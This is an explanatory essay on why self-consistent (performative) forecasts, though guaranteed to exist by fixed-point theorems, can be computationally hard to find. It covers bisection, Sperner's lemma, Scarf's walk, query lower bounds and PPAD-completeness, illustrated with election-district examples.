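# The computational hardness of finding self-consistent forecasts

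## What is a self-consistent forecast, and why is knowing that one exists not enough?

A self-consistent forecast is a published forecast that still comes true after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples of reactions to forecasts. A video service that predicts a visitor will like a clip displays it prominently, which makes a click more likely. A traffic service that predicts an empty road attracts drivers, who then fill it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that such reactions make accurate public forecasts of the economy impossible.

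Morgenstern was too pessimistic, at least in principle. Under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast will remain accurate after people react to its publication. Mathematicians can prove that such a forecast exists without identifying it, but for some patterns of reaction, finding it takes more computing than anyone could ever carry out.

### One published number

After everyone has seen a forecast p, the true probability of the event is f(p). The function f is the outcome map (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the response function). A forecast is self-consistent when f(p) = p, which makes it a fixed point of f.

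Suppose that a party's chance of winning a seat is f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p, where p is the announced forecast. Good news makes its supporters complacent, so each ten-point rise in the forecast lowers the party's real chance by five points. Announcing 0.8 makes the chance 0.4, announcing 0.4 makes it 0.6, and announcing 0.6 makes it 0.5. The only forecast that matches the chance it produces is the solution to p = 0.8 - 0.5p, which is p = 0.8/1.5, or about 0.533.

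The residual is the distance between a forecast and the outcome it brings about. In the party example, it is 0.4 for an announcement of 0.8, 0.05 for an announcement of 0.5, and zero at the solution. A forecast is approximately self-consistent if its residual is at most some stated tolerance ε. With ε = 0.03, any forecast between about 0.513 and 0.553 qualifies. Computers need a tolerance because an exact solution can have endless digits. For example, the outcome map f(p) = 1 - p² has its fixed point at 0.618..., an irrational number. In the party example, a small residual also means the forecast is close to the exact solution, but with other outcome maps, a forecast can have a small residual and still be far from any exact solution.

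Self-consistency is a weak requirement. Some outcome maps have several fixed points. For example, a forecast that a shaky bank will collapse may come true because depositors withdraw their money, while a forecast that it will survive may come true because they leave their money in. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) constructs cases in which forecasts match outcomes perfectly on average but explain none of the variation in them.

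### Many districts

Forecasters usually publish several numbers at once. For example, a forecaster might publish a party's chance of winning each of d districts, and the campaigns might read the list and shift money, staff and candidate visits in response. Campaigns do shift their effort between races. *Battle lines shift in House races as Republicans retreat from front-line districts* (Beaumont, Cappelletti and Catalini, 2026) reports that in October 2026, three weeks before the US midterm elections, the House Republicans' leading super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit but only independently of the candidates) cancelled its spending in four races and raised it in 16 others. The article does not trace the decision to any published forecast, and campaigns have their own polls. But Marketplace's *For campaigns election forecasting can provide guidance on how to spend money* (2020),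 about The Economist's models for House and Senate races, makes the link in its headline. Those models used fundraising as an input, so money could affect the forecast as well as be affected by it.

Two districts are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose that a high forecast in one district leads the party to move effort to the other:

- District 1: f₁ = 0.6 - 0.3p₁ + 0.3p₂
- District 2: f₂ = 0.4 + 0.3p₁ - 0.3p₂

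Announcing 0.6 and 0.4 produces true chances of 0.54 and 0.46. The forecaster might now repair the first number alone, lowering it to 0.554, which is right so long as the second stays at 0.4. But the second district's true chance is then about 0.446, and correcting the second number spoils the first. Only the pair 0.5625 and 0.4375 gets both right at once. (With several numbers the residual needs a rule for combining the gaps. The largest gap in any one district will do, which makes it 0.06 for the first announcement; some authors use straight-line distance instead.)

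This pair of equations takes a minute to solve with school algebra. Real campaigns react in more complicated ways, such as giving up on one district and doubling their spending in a close one, and a forecast for the whole House of Representatives involves 435 interdependent districts.

The dimension of the problem, d, is the count of published numbers. It depends heavily on what the forecaster chooses to publish, but not on how many voters or advertisements lie behind those numbers. Separate chances for each district leave out how the results are related. If the party has a chance of 0.5 in each of two districts, its chance of winning both could be anything from 0 to 0.5. A full joint forecast gives a probability for every combination of results. For n yes-or-no events there are 2ⁿ combinations. The probabilities add up to 1, so the last one follows from the others and the forecaster needs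 to publish only 2ⁿ - 1 numbers, which is 3 for two districts and 1,023 for ten.

Designers of prediction markets, where traders bet on future events, ran into this explosion in the number of outcomes early. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) describes a US presidential election as having 2⁵⁰ possible outcomes, with one winner per state, and *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (2012) counts about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ outcomes for a single tournament. A forecast that gives a probability for every outcome would be too long to write out, let alone adjust until it was self-consistent. A list of d separate probabilities is much shorter, and the hardness results are interesting because they apply even to these short lists.

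### Existence without a location

When the forecast is a single number and f is continuous, a graph shows that a self-consistent forecast must exist. The graph is a square with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of f starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve has no breaks, it must cross or touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is self-consistent.

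Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to any finite number of dimensions: every continuous function from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has a fixed point. John Nash used the theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium. Ganor, Karthik and Pálvölgyi (2019) call it a cornerstone of economic theory in *On Communication Complexity of Fixed Point Computation*.

The set of possible district forecasts meets the conditions. It is closed and bounded because each number lies between 0 and 1, inclusive, and it is convex because the average of any two forecasts is also a forecast. If a forecaster may publish only the labels "likely" and "unlikely", the set is not convex, and a self-consistent forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist.

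Continuity requires that a tiny change in the forecast never cause a jump in the outcome, which is an assumption about how people react. It fails if donors give enough money to make victory certain whenever the forecast is below 0.5, and otherwise give nothing, making defeat certain. Every forecast below 0.5 then leads to a victory probability of 1, and every other forecast leads to 0, so no forecast is self-consistent. With many donors whose thresholds differ slightly, the outcome changes more smoothly, so continuity is often a fair approximation.

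When its conditions hold, the theorem guarantees that the set contains a fixed point but does not locate it. The usual proofs assume that no fixed point exists and derive a contradiction, so they don't give the forecaster a forecast to publish.

Herbert Simon wrote about election forecasts, and Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954). They answered Morgenstern by using fixed-point theorems to prove that a correct public forecast exists. As Perdomo points out, they did not address how to find one efficiently.

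A self-consistent forecast does not always exist. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of exchange under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. The computational question assumes that a forecast exists and concerns how hard it is to find.

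### Three kinds of access to the outcome map

A forecaster also has to know something about f. Palacio-Vera (2023) observes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that, in the 1954 setting, this means knowing every equation of the model, including how far people will believe the forecast. He concludes that a correct forecast may exist but the forecaster may never learn what it is. This lack of information is a different obstacle from a lack of computing time, and how the two combine depends on the forecaster's access to f.

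The forecaster gets the most information about f from a written description, either a formula or a program whose code it can read. Theorists usually take this description to be an arithmetic circuit, a list of elementary operations that turns p into f(p). The forecaster can exploit any structure in the description, as the algebra above did with the two district equations. Difficulty is measured by the number of computing steps. In this setting, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proved that finding a close relative of the self-consistent forecast is PPAD-complete, which makes it about as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game.

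A simulator gives the forecaster less information than a written description of f. The forecaster enters a candidate p, and the simulator returns f(p) without showing how it was computed. Each such evaluation is a query, and difficulty is measured by the number of queries needed. *Computations and Complexities of Tarski's Fixed Points and Supermodular Games* (2020) notes that problems usually get much harder in this setting, because the hidden function can be anything, including a function that no short program computes. Theorists like the setting because they can prove lower bounds on the number of queries outright, whereas hardness results for written descriptions rest on conjectures about computation. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) follows the usual practice of using circuits for its hardness theorems and evaluation queries for its other results.

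Often the forecaster has neither and can only publish forecasts and observe what follows. Perdomo assumes this setting, where the map from forecasts to outcomes is unknown. This approach works poorly for elections, because each query takes a whole election and returns a win or a loss instead of a probability. Estimating a probability near one half with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 repetitions under the same forecast, or two centuries of elections held every other year. The standard theory also assumes that the same forecast always produces the same distribution of outcomes, which is implausible for campaigns over two centuries. Publishing works better for a recommendation service, which can observe thousands of responses in an afternoon.

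Given a description or an exact simulator of f, one can check a proposed forecast p by computing f(p) once and comparing the result with p. The only hard part is finding a p that passes this check.

### What counts as hard

Computer scientists judge a method by how much more computation it needs as the problem grows. For d districts, one method might need d² queries, while a method that tries every combination of a high or low number for each district needs 2ᵈ. The last column shows how long the second method takes at a million queries a second.

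| Districts d | d² | 2ᵈ | Time for 2ᵈ queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 | a thousandth of a second |
| 20 | 400 | 1,048,576 | one second |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 36 years |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Growth like d² or d³ is polynomial, and growth like 2ᵈ is exponential. Faster hardware barely helps with exponential growth. On a computer a thousand times faster, the d² method can handle about 32 times as many districts in the same time, but the 2ᵈ method can handle only about ten more.

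An algorithm is usually considered efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Here the input includes the description of f and the digits of the tolerance ε. A tolerance of one millionth takes only a few digits to write down, but a method whose number of steps is proportional to 1/ε needs about a million steps to reach it. The running time of such a method is exponential in the number of digits.

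Polynomial time is a rough standard for efficiency. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, concedes that an algorithm taking 1.00000001ⁿ steps would be faster in practice than one taking n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, and that some growth rates fall between polynomial and exponential. He defends the standard because polynomial time has matched "efficient in practice" often enough for theorists to trust it.

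A more important qualification for forecasting is that hardness results of this kind usually concern the worst case. Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm by its slowest performance on any input of a given size, so a problem is hard in this sense if every algorithm is slow on at least some inputs. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (Roughgarden, 2020) collects examples in which this kind of analysis is misleading. The best known is the simplex method for linear programming, the problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. The method takes exponential time on some contrived inputs, but it routinely solves practical problems with millions of variables.

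The simplex example slightly overstates the case for optimism. The simplex method is only one algorithm, and others solve every linear program in polynomial time, so the problem itself was never hard in the sense used here. Clustering, which means sorting data points into natural groups, is a closer parallel. Almost every version of it is hard in the worst case for all algorithms, assuming the standard conjectures, yet simple methods regularly find sensible groups in real data. Roughgarden suggests this may be because the hard inputs are shapeless clouds of points that no one would want to group.

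Finding self-consistent forecasts could turn out the same way. Worst-case hardness rules out a fast method that works for every outcome map, but a fast method may still exist for the maps that real campaigns generate. We can't assume, though, that those maps are easy. Aaronson replies to people who dismiss such results as irrelevant to economics that anyone who thinks it matters that equilibria exist should also think it matters that finding them is hard. The same argument applies to the theorems of 1954, which cover every continuous outcome map, including contrived ones.

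## How fast does the search grow as a forecast covers more quantities?

A forecaster who publishes one number can find a self-consistent forecast with a few queries by bisection, if the outcome f(p) is a continuous function of the forecast p. The forecaster queries the midpoint of the interval. If the outcome there is above the forecast, the curve of f must cross the diagonal in the upper half, so a fixed point, where f(p) = p, lies in that half. If the outcome is below the forecast, a fixed point lies in the lower half. Each query halves the interval left to search.

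The complacent party again has f(p) = 0.8 - 0.5p. Announcing 0.5 gives 0.55, which is higher, so the forecaster keeps the interval from 0.5 to 1. Announcing 0.75 gives 0.425, which is lower, so the interval shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75. After seven queries, the interval runs from about 0.531 to 0.539 and contains the solution at 0.533. Its width is 1/128, which is below 0.01. Twenty queries would bring the width below a millionth.

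A narrow interval gives a small residual only if the outcome map isn't too steep. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which the map can magnify a change in the forecast. The midpoint of an interval of width w is at most w/2 from a fixed point, so its residual is at most (L + 1)w/2. Raising L from 1 to 1,000 adds only nine queries here.

### Why halving fails with two numbers

With two districts, a query shows whether each number came out too high or too low, but that no longer shows where the solution is. Suppose that a good forecast in district 2 encourages the party's voters in district 1, while a good forecast in district 1 draws effort away from district 2:

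- District 1: f₁ = 0.3 + 0.5p₂
- District 2: f₂ = 0.3 - 0.25p₁

The only self-consistent forecast is 0.4 for district 1 and 0.2 for district 2. If the forecaster announces 0.5 for both, the outcomes are 0.55 and 0.175. The outcome in district 1 is above its forecast only because the forecast for district 2 is much too high. A forecaster who bisected on district 1 alone would keep only forecasts above 0.5 there and discard the solution.

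A natural fix is to run one bisection inside another. For each candidate p₁, the forecaster finds a p₂ that is right given p₁, then checks whether p₁ is too high or too low. This works for these two equations. In general, though, several values of p₂ may be right for the same p₁, and the one the inner search finds may jump as p₁ changes. The outer search can then close in on the jump, where there is no solution.

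### Colouring a triangle of forecasts

The search needs a replacement for the change of sign that makes bisection work, and Sperner's lemma, a 1928 result about coloured triangles, provides one. The simplest case is one seat with three candidates, A, B and C. A forecast gives each a chance of winning, and the chances add up to 1, so any two of them determine the third. The possible forecasts form a triangle whose corners stand for certain victory by A, B or C.

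The forecaster cuts this triangle into many small ones and queries f at their corners. The forecaster then gives each corner the colour of a candidate whose chance falls when that corner's forecast is published. If publishing (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) produces (0.45, 0.25, 0.3), the chances of A and B both fall, so either colour will do. Some candidate's chance must fall unless the forecast is self-consistent, because both sets of chances add up to 1. Yannakakis uses this colouring rule for any number of outcomes in *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008).

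The rule constrains the colours along the edge of the big triangle. A candidate with a forecast of zero can't fall any further, so the corner where A is certain to win must be coloured A, and every point on the side between the A and B corners must be coloured A or B. The other corners and sides follow the same pattern. Sperner's lemma states that every colouring that meets these edge conditions has an odd number of small triangles with corners of all three colours, and therefore at least one. The lemma holds in any dimension and is also used outside forecasting. *Connected EF1 Allocations Exist in Discrete Chore Cutting* (2026), for example, applies it to the fair division of chores.

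Every forecast in a three-coloured triangle has a small residual. Let δ be the most that any candidate's chance can differ between two points of the same small triangle. At the corner with A's colour, A's outcome is below A's forecast. Moving from that corner to any other point in the triangle changes A's forecast by at most δ and A's outcome by at most Lδ, so A's outcome there exceeds A's forecast by less than (L + 1)δ. The same holds for B and C, starting from the corners with their colours. The three gaps, each an outcome minus its forecast, add up to zero. Since none is above (L + 1)δ, none can be below -2(L + 1)δ, and the residual is at most 2(L + 1)δ.

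For L = 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, δ must be 0.0025. Each side then has 400 divisions, which makes 160,000 small triangles with 80,601 distinct corners. The forecaster gets only an approximately self-consistent forecast. As Yannakakis notes, the three-coloured triangle need not contain an exact fixed point and may be far from all of them.

### Scarf's walk

Querying all 80,601 corners is guaranteed to find a three-coloured triangle. In 1967 the economist Herbert Scarf published a method that usually needs far fewer queries because it follows a trail to such a triangle.

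We can treat each small triangle as a room, and each edge with an A at one end and a B at the other as a door. A room with all three colours has exactly one door. A room whose corners include A and B but not C has two, and every other room has none. Doors to the outside lie only on the side of the large triangle between its A and B corners. The colour changes an odd number of times along that side, so the number of outside doors is odd.

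The forecaster enters through one of the outside doors. If the room has a second door, the forecaster leaves through it into the next room or back outside. The walk can't visit a room twice, because that room would need a third door. Since there are finitely many rooms, the walk ends either in a three-coloured room or back outside. Each walk that leads back outside uses two outside doors, and the number of outside doors is odd, so at least one of them must lead to a three-coloured room. This argument also proves the lemma. Each new room shares two corners with the last one, so each step needs at most one query.

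Scarf worked with groupings of points that he called primitive sets. Harold Kuhn introduced the version with triangles in 1968, and most later general-purpose methods adopted it, according to *Matching Algorithmic Bounds for Finding a Brouwer Fixed Point* (Chen and Deng, 2008). With d free numbers, the rooms become simplices, the higher-dimensional counterparts of triangles, and the doors become faces that carry d of the d + 1 colours.

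The walk can pass through a large share of the rooms. With 400 divisions a side, two free numbers give 160,000 rooms and ten give about 10²⁶. The forecaster also can't tell how much of the walk is left. *Paths Beyond Local Search* (Xi Chen and Teng, 2007) illustrates this with a story about two new employees who each take a million steps. The one following a path of steady improvements ends up with an answer 10 per cent better than the initial one, while the one following a path towards an equilibrium of a game has no answer to hand in.

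### A limit on every method that only asks questions

Scarf suspected that his method would typically take polynomial time in the number of variables, but he left the worst case open. Hirsch, Papadimitriou and Vavasis settled the worst case in 1989 for his method and all others that use only evaluations of the map. According to the abstract of the 1987 conference version, *Exponential lower bounds for finding Brouwer fixed points*, the worst-case number of steps is exponential in both the number of digits of accuracy and the number of variables.

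As Anagnostides and colleagues restate the theorem, for d of at least 3 every such method needs at least

c((1/ε - 10)M)^(d-2)

queries on some outcome map, where c is an absolute constant. M is the Lipschitz constant of the gap f(p) - p and not of f itself, though the two differ by at most 1. With ε = 0.01, M = 1 and d = 10, the formula gives 90⁸, or about 4 × 10¹⁵, times c. If c were 1, a simulator answering a million queries a second would need about 136 years. Each additional published number multiplies the bound by 90.

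The proof works like a game of battleships against a cheat, whom mathematicians call an adversary. The cheat answers "miss" for as long as possible and only then places the ship, on squares the player hasn't shot at. If the cheat can always do this after a hundred shots, no strategy is guaranteed to find the ship within a hundred shots, because an honest opponent might have chosen the same position at the start. For fixed points, the adversary's answers must all fit some outcome map that is continuous and no steeper than allowed.

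A hidden path makes this possible. *The Randomized Query Complexity of Finding a Tarski Fixed Point* (2024) traces the device to the 1989 paper. Chen and Deng's version is a game on a d-dimensional grid with m points a side. Bob knows where the path starts and wants to find where it ends. If he asks about a point off the path, he learns only that it is off the path. If he asks about a point on the path, he sees the path from its start to just past that point. His opponent Alice makes up the path as the game goes on. Chen and Deng proved that after (m/256)^(d-1) questions she can still choose among at least m^d/8 paths with different ends, all consistent with her answers. On a three-dimensional grid with 2,560 points a side, that leaves about two billion possible ends after 100 questions. They then turn each path into an outcome map whose only fixed point is the path's end. The map's value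 at any point depends only on the nearby part of the path, so a forecaster querying the map is in Bob's position.

### How close the best methods come

For d of 3 or more, the 1989 lower bound grew like (M/ε)^(d-2), while the best known method took about (M/ε)^d queries, no better than trying every point on a fine grid. Chen and Deng raised the lower bound and found a faster method, showing that the number of queries needed grows like (M/ε)^(d-1) for each fixed d.

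Chen and Deng's method makes bisection work again, but each cut takes many queries. In two dimensions, each forecast can be given an arrow pointing to the outcome it brings about. If the arrows turn through a full circle over one trip around the edge of a region, the region must contain a fixed point. When the region is cut in two, the arrows still make a nonzero net number of full turns around the boundary of at least one half. The forecaster must query points all along the cut to find out which half. Chen and Deng introduced a counting rule that plays the same role in every dimension.

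The exponent comes from the size of the cut. With one number, a single point divides the interval, so a cut takes one query. With two numbers, the cut is a line and takes about M/ε queries, and with three it is a plane and takes about (M/ε)². Later cuts are smaller, so the whole search takes only a few times as many queries as the first cut. The table gives the growth for M = 1 and ε = 0.01, leaving out constant factors.

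| Published numbers d | Trying every grid point | Halving with full cuts | 1989 lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 90 |
| 5 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 7 × 10⁵ |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Chen and Deng's theorem applies only when M/ε is above 192d³, so for ten numbers with M = 1 the tolerance would have to be finer than about one part in 192,000. The result is best read as a statement about accuracy. For ten numbers, each further decimal digit multiplies the worst-case number of queries by about a billion, whereas bisection on one number needs three or four more queries.

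Someone forecasting hundreds of districts to within a few percentage points needs a result for a fixed tolerance as d grows. Rubinstein's *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that, for some constant tolerance, every method needs a number of queries exponential in d. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 1989 construction already implies something similar for a discrete version of the problem, on a grid with a constant number of points per side. A coarse tolerance therefore doesn't avoid exponential growth in general, although the constant in Rubinstein's theorem may be far smaller than any tolerance a forecaster would care about.

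### Chance, quantum computers and parallel queries

The adversary argument above applies to a forecaster who chooses each query by a fixed rule from the earlier answers. A forecaster who picks queries at random is harder to fool, and in some related problems randomness greatly reduces the number of queries. One such problem is finding a local optimum, a grid point at least as high as its neighbours. Without randomness, this takes about n^(d-1) queries on a grid with n points a side, the same as for fixed points. In 1983 David Aldous found a randomised method that takes about √d × n^(d/2). For n = 100 and d = 10, this reduces the number of queries from about 10¹⁸ to about 3 × 10¹⁰.

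Aldous's method samples many points at random and climbs from the highest. The highest sample tends to be near the end of its uphill path, so the climb is short. A path to a fixed point has no equivalent of height, so even if a random query lands on the path, the forecaster can't tell how far away the end is. Chen and Teng proved that for large n, even randomised methods need at least (n/c^d)^(d-1) queries on average, where c is a constant. Up to a factor that depends on d, that is as many as a deterministic method needs. Rubinstein's bound for a constant tolerance also applies to randomised methods.

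Quantum computers need fewer queries, but the number still grows exponentially in d. Chen and Deng report a lower bound of order n^((d-1)/2) for quantum queries and an upper bound of order n^(d/2). In the example with n = 100 and d = 10, these come to 10⁹ and 10¹⁰.

A forecaster with many copies of the simulator could also send queries in large batches. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (2021) gives the number of queries needed when each batch must finish before the next begins. For ten numbers, a single batch needs about (1/ε)^10 queries, enough to try the whole grid. Two batches need about (1/ε)^9.09, and further batches lower the exponent towards 9 but never below it. Parallel machines shorten the wait but don't greatly reduce the total number of queries. The figures are the same for randomised methods.

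### What the query bounds leave open

All of these lower bounds concern the worst outcome map of a given steepness. In *Smoothed Analysis of Nash Equilibrium and Fixed Point Computation*, Attias, Dagan and colleagues (2025) study how small random disturbances to that map affect the search. In their model the expected running time falls from (1/ε)^O(d) to 2^O(d) × log(1/ε), where O(d) stands for a quantity at most proportional to d. For a fixed d, each extra digit of precision then adds a roughly constant amount of time, much as in bisection. However, they show that exponential growth in d, the number of published quantities, is unavoidable even with the disturbances. The model therefore gives no support to Scarf's guess that the time typically grows polynomially in the number of variables, although methods descended from his remain in wide use when d is small.

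Knowing the form of the outcome map can help far more. If the forecaster knows that every district's outcome is a linear function of all the forecasts, as in the examples above, they can find the constant terms with one query that sets every forecast to 0. They can then find each district's coefficients with one more query per district, setting that district's forecast to 1 and the rest to 0. For 435 districts, 436 queries are enough to recover the whole map, and the forecaster can then look for a self-consistent forecast by solving a system of linear equations. The lower bounds don't apply here because Alice's maps are far from linear, so a forecaster who knows the map is linear can rule them all out in advance.

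The bounds also count only queries, so they hold even if the forecaster can do unlimited computing between queries, as Bernasconi and colleagues point out for their own bound. They apply only when the forecaster can learn about f solely by querying it. A problem can be easy when measured in queries but hard when measured in computing steps. For maps that always shrink distances, Chen, Li and Yannakakis found a method in 2024 that needs few queries but a great deal of computing between them. In PureCircuit, a puzzle about assigning consistent values to the parts of a circuit, the solver is given the whole circuit, so no query bound applies, yet the problem is PPAD-complete.

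A forecaster who can read the description of f may therefore succeed where one who can only query f would fail. If the program for a hidden-path map contains a list of the points on the path, the forecaster can read off the last entry. Most paths of that length have no description much shorter than such a list. But some short programs define a very long path by a rule that gives the next point from the current one, without including the endpoint. Finding the end from the rule is the End-of-the-Line problem, which defines the class PPAD.

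## What does it mean that finding fixed points and Nash equilibria is PPAD-complete?

The query bounds do not apply to a forecaster who can read the program for the outcome map f. Theorists have shown that this forecaster's search is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD, though nobody has proved that it must be slow. They have shown the same hardness for finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, which is a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Problems with this status are called PPAD-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all the others.

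### Searches that always have an answer

Brouwer's theorem ensures that an approximately self-consistent forecast exists, and a single run of f is enough to check a proposed one. In the 1980s Nimrod Megiddo and Christos Papadimitriou defined the class of search problems with these two properties and called it TFNP. Factoring belongs to it, because every whole number above 1 has prime factors and multiplying them checks the result. Finding the shortest tour of a list of cities probably does not belong to it. A shortest tour always exists, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a given tour is the shortest.

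TFNP is part of NP, the class of search problems whose answers, if they exist, are quick to check. Researchers usually argue that a problem in NP is hard by proving it NP-complete, which means that every problem in NP can be translated into it. The standard example is satisfiability, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true, or report that there are none. Goldberg (2011), in *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria*, explains Megiddo's argument that a problem in TFNP is very unlikely to be NP-complete.

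Suppose that satisfiability did translate into finding self-consistent forecasts. One program would turn each formula into an outcome map. A second would turn any self-consistent forecast for that map into either a solution of the formula or the answer that it has none. If a formula has no solution, its outcome map still has a self-consistent forecast, and that forecast would be a short proof that the formula has no solution. Anyone could check the proof by rebuilding the map, testing the forecast and running the second program. Every formula without a solution would then have a short proof of that fact, so NP would equal coNP. The obvious proof for a formula with 300 variables goes through all 2³⁰⁰ combinations of values. Theorists think that short proofs for all such formulas are almost as unlikely as fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

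The argument depends on the forecaster accepting any self-consistent forecast. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou note in their short overview *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* that finding a Nash equilibrium in which a particular strategy has positive probability is NP-complete, because some games have no such equilibrium. A forecaster who insists on a self-consistent forecast with some extra feature can face the same difficulty.

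TFNP has no known hardest problem to compare others with, partly because there is no general way to tell from a problem's definition whether it always has an answer. Papadimitriou therefore sorted the problems by the reason their answers exist. One class relies on the pigeonhole principle: if a function sends n items to n - 1 places, two must share a place. Another relies on a fact that Goldberg illustrates with a maze: an explorer who enters by the only entrance must eventually reach a dead end or a fork. PPAD relies on a version of this fact for paths with a direction.

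### End-of-the-Line

The problem that defines PPAD is End-of-the-Line. The input is a pair of circuits, S for "successor" and P for "predecessor", each of which maps n-bit strings to n-bit strings. The 2ⁿ strings are the nodes of a graph, with an arrow from x to y when S(x) = y and P(y) = x. Each node has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate paths and loops.

The string of n zeros is the start of a path: P maps it to itself and S maps it to something else. The task is to find a node x that meets one of two conditions:

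- P(S(x)) ≠ x, so that no arrow leaves x and a path ends there.
- S(P(x)) ≠ x and x is not the string of zeros, so that another path starts at x.

With n = 3 there are eight nodes, and the two circuits might give these values:

| Node x | S(x) | P(x) | Place in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 101 | 000 | known start |
| 101 | 011 | 000 | middle of the first path |
| 011 | 110 | 101 | middle of the first path |
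| 110 | 110 | 011 | end of the first path: an answer |
| 010 | 111 | 010 | start of a second path: an answer |
| 111 | 111 | 010 | end of the second path: an answer |
| 001 | 100 | 100 | loop |
| 100 | 001 | 001 | loop |

There are three answers. Every path has two ends, so the total number of ends is even. One end is given in the problem and the others are the answers, so the number of answers is always odd and at least one must exist.

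The solver can write out the whole table for eight nodes, but for n = 300 it would have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ rows, even though the circuits might have only a few thousand parts. Finding the neighbours of any node is still easy, but working out the overall shape of the graph is much harder. The end of the path is easy to see for some circuits. For example, if S adds 1 to a binary number and P subtracts 1, the path ends at the string of 300 ones. For circuits in general, nobody knows a method that reliably beats following the path or checking the nodes one at a time.

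Any end of any path counts as a solution, so the problem is easier than it may look. In the toy example, 010 and 111 are answers even though the path from 000 never reaches them. Papadimitriou proved that finding the far end of the path from the known start is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Scarf's walk follows one path to its end, which is more than the forecaster needs. So does the Lemke-Howson algorithm, a standard method for two-player games. Goldberg reports that computing the particular equilibrium this algorithm finds is also PSPACE-complete.

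A reduction from problem A to problem B consists of two fast programs. One turns any input of A into an input of B, and the other turns any answer to that input of B back into an answer for A. In a 1994 paper, Papadimitriou defined PPAD as the class of search problems that reduce to End-of-the-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it is in PPAD and End-of-the-Line also reduces to it. Proving that finding fixed points is PPAD-complete therefore takes two reductions, one in each direction.

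### From forecasts to paths

Most of the translation from fixed points to End-of-the-Line is already in Scarf's walk. The triangular rooms become the graph's nodes, and the doors between them, each with an A at one end and a B at the other, become the arrows.

We must be able to work out each arrow's direction from one room alone, so every arrow goes through its door with A on the left and B on the right. A room with corners A, A and B has two doors. A walker who enters through one with A on the left also leaves through the other with A on the left, so all the arrows on a path point the same way along it.

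End-of-the-Line also requires a single known start, but the A-B side of the large triangle may have several outside doors. Goldberg therefore glues a fan of extra triangles to that side, each joining the same corner of the large triangle to two neighbouring points on the side. The outer edge of the fan has only one door, where the path begins.

Every other end of a path is a room with all three colours, and the forecasts in such a room have a small residual. With a tolerance of 10⁻³⁰ and a Lipschitz constant of 1, there are about 1.6 × 10⁶¹ rooms, far too many to list, so S and P compute each step from a room's coordinates. They run f at the room's three corners, work out the colours and return the room on the other side of the correct door. The construction extends to any number of published numbers, so the search for an approximately self-consistent forecast is in PPAD whenever f has a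 short, fast program and a known Lipschitz constant.

### From paths to forecasts

The other translation starts with arbitrary circuits S and P and must produce a continuous outcome map whose fixed points reveal the ends of paths. Papadimitriou first did this for maps with three published numbers. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2009) describe a simplified version in their full paper, which has the same title as their overview.

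A forecast of three numbers is a point in a cube. The construction divides the cube into small cells and gives each one of four pushes, where α is a tiny positive number:

- push 1: (α, 0, 0)
- push 2: (0, α, 0)
- push 3: (0, 0, α)
- push 0: (-α, -α, -α)

At the centre of a cell, the outcome is the forecast plus the cell's push. Between centres, the outcome map blends the pushes of the nearest cells, which keeps it continuous. The map has a fixed point only where the blended push is zero, which requires all four pushes. A blend without push 0 raises at least one of the three numbers. A blend with push 0 but without push 1 lowers the first number. Similarly, if push 0 is present, leaving out push 2 lowers the second number and leaving out push 3 lowers the third.

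Most of the cube has push 0. A thin wire runs through it, following the paths of the End-of-the-Line graph. Each node has a fixed place near one edge of the cube and another near a second edge, and a bent stretch of wire joins the two places. If an arrow runs from u to v, another bent stretch joins the second place of u to the first place of v. The cells touching the wire have pushes 1, 2 and 3, arranged around it like insulation. Push 0 surrounds the insulation but touches all three other pushes at once only where the wire stops, exposing its core. This doesn't happen at the wire's known start, because it lies in a corner of the cube where the walls have pushes 1, 2 and 3 and the insulation joins onto them.

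The program for this map is short even if the wire is extremely long. It computes the push at any point by comparing the point's coordinates with the places where wire might run and using S and P to check whether wire runs there. A forecaster who finds a good enough approximate fixed point has found an exposed end of the wire, and the point's coordinates identify a node that solves End-of-the-Line.

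A good enough approximation has to be extremely precise. For nodes of n bits, the cells have sides of length 2^-(n+4), and the paper suggests setting α to the square of that length. With n = 100, α is about 2 × 10⁻⁶³. No forecast has a residual above α, so every possible announcement would come true to more than sixty decimal places, and the hard part is getting the later digits right.

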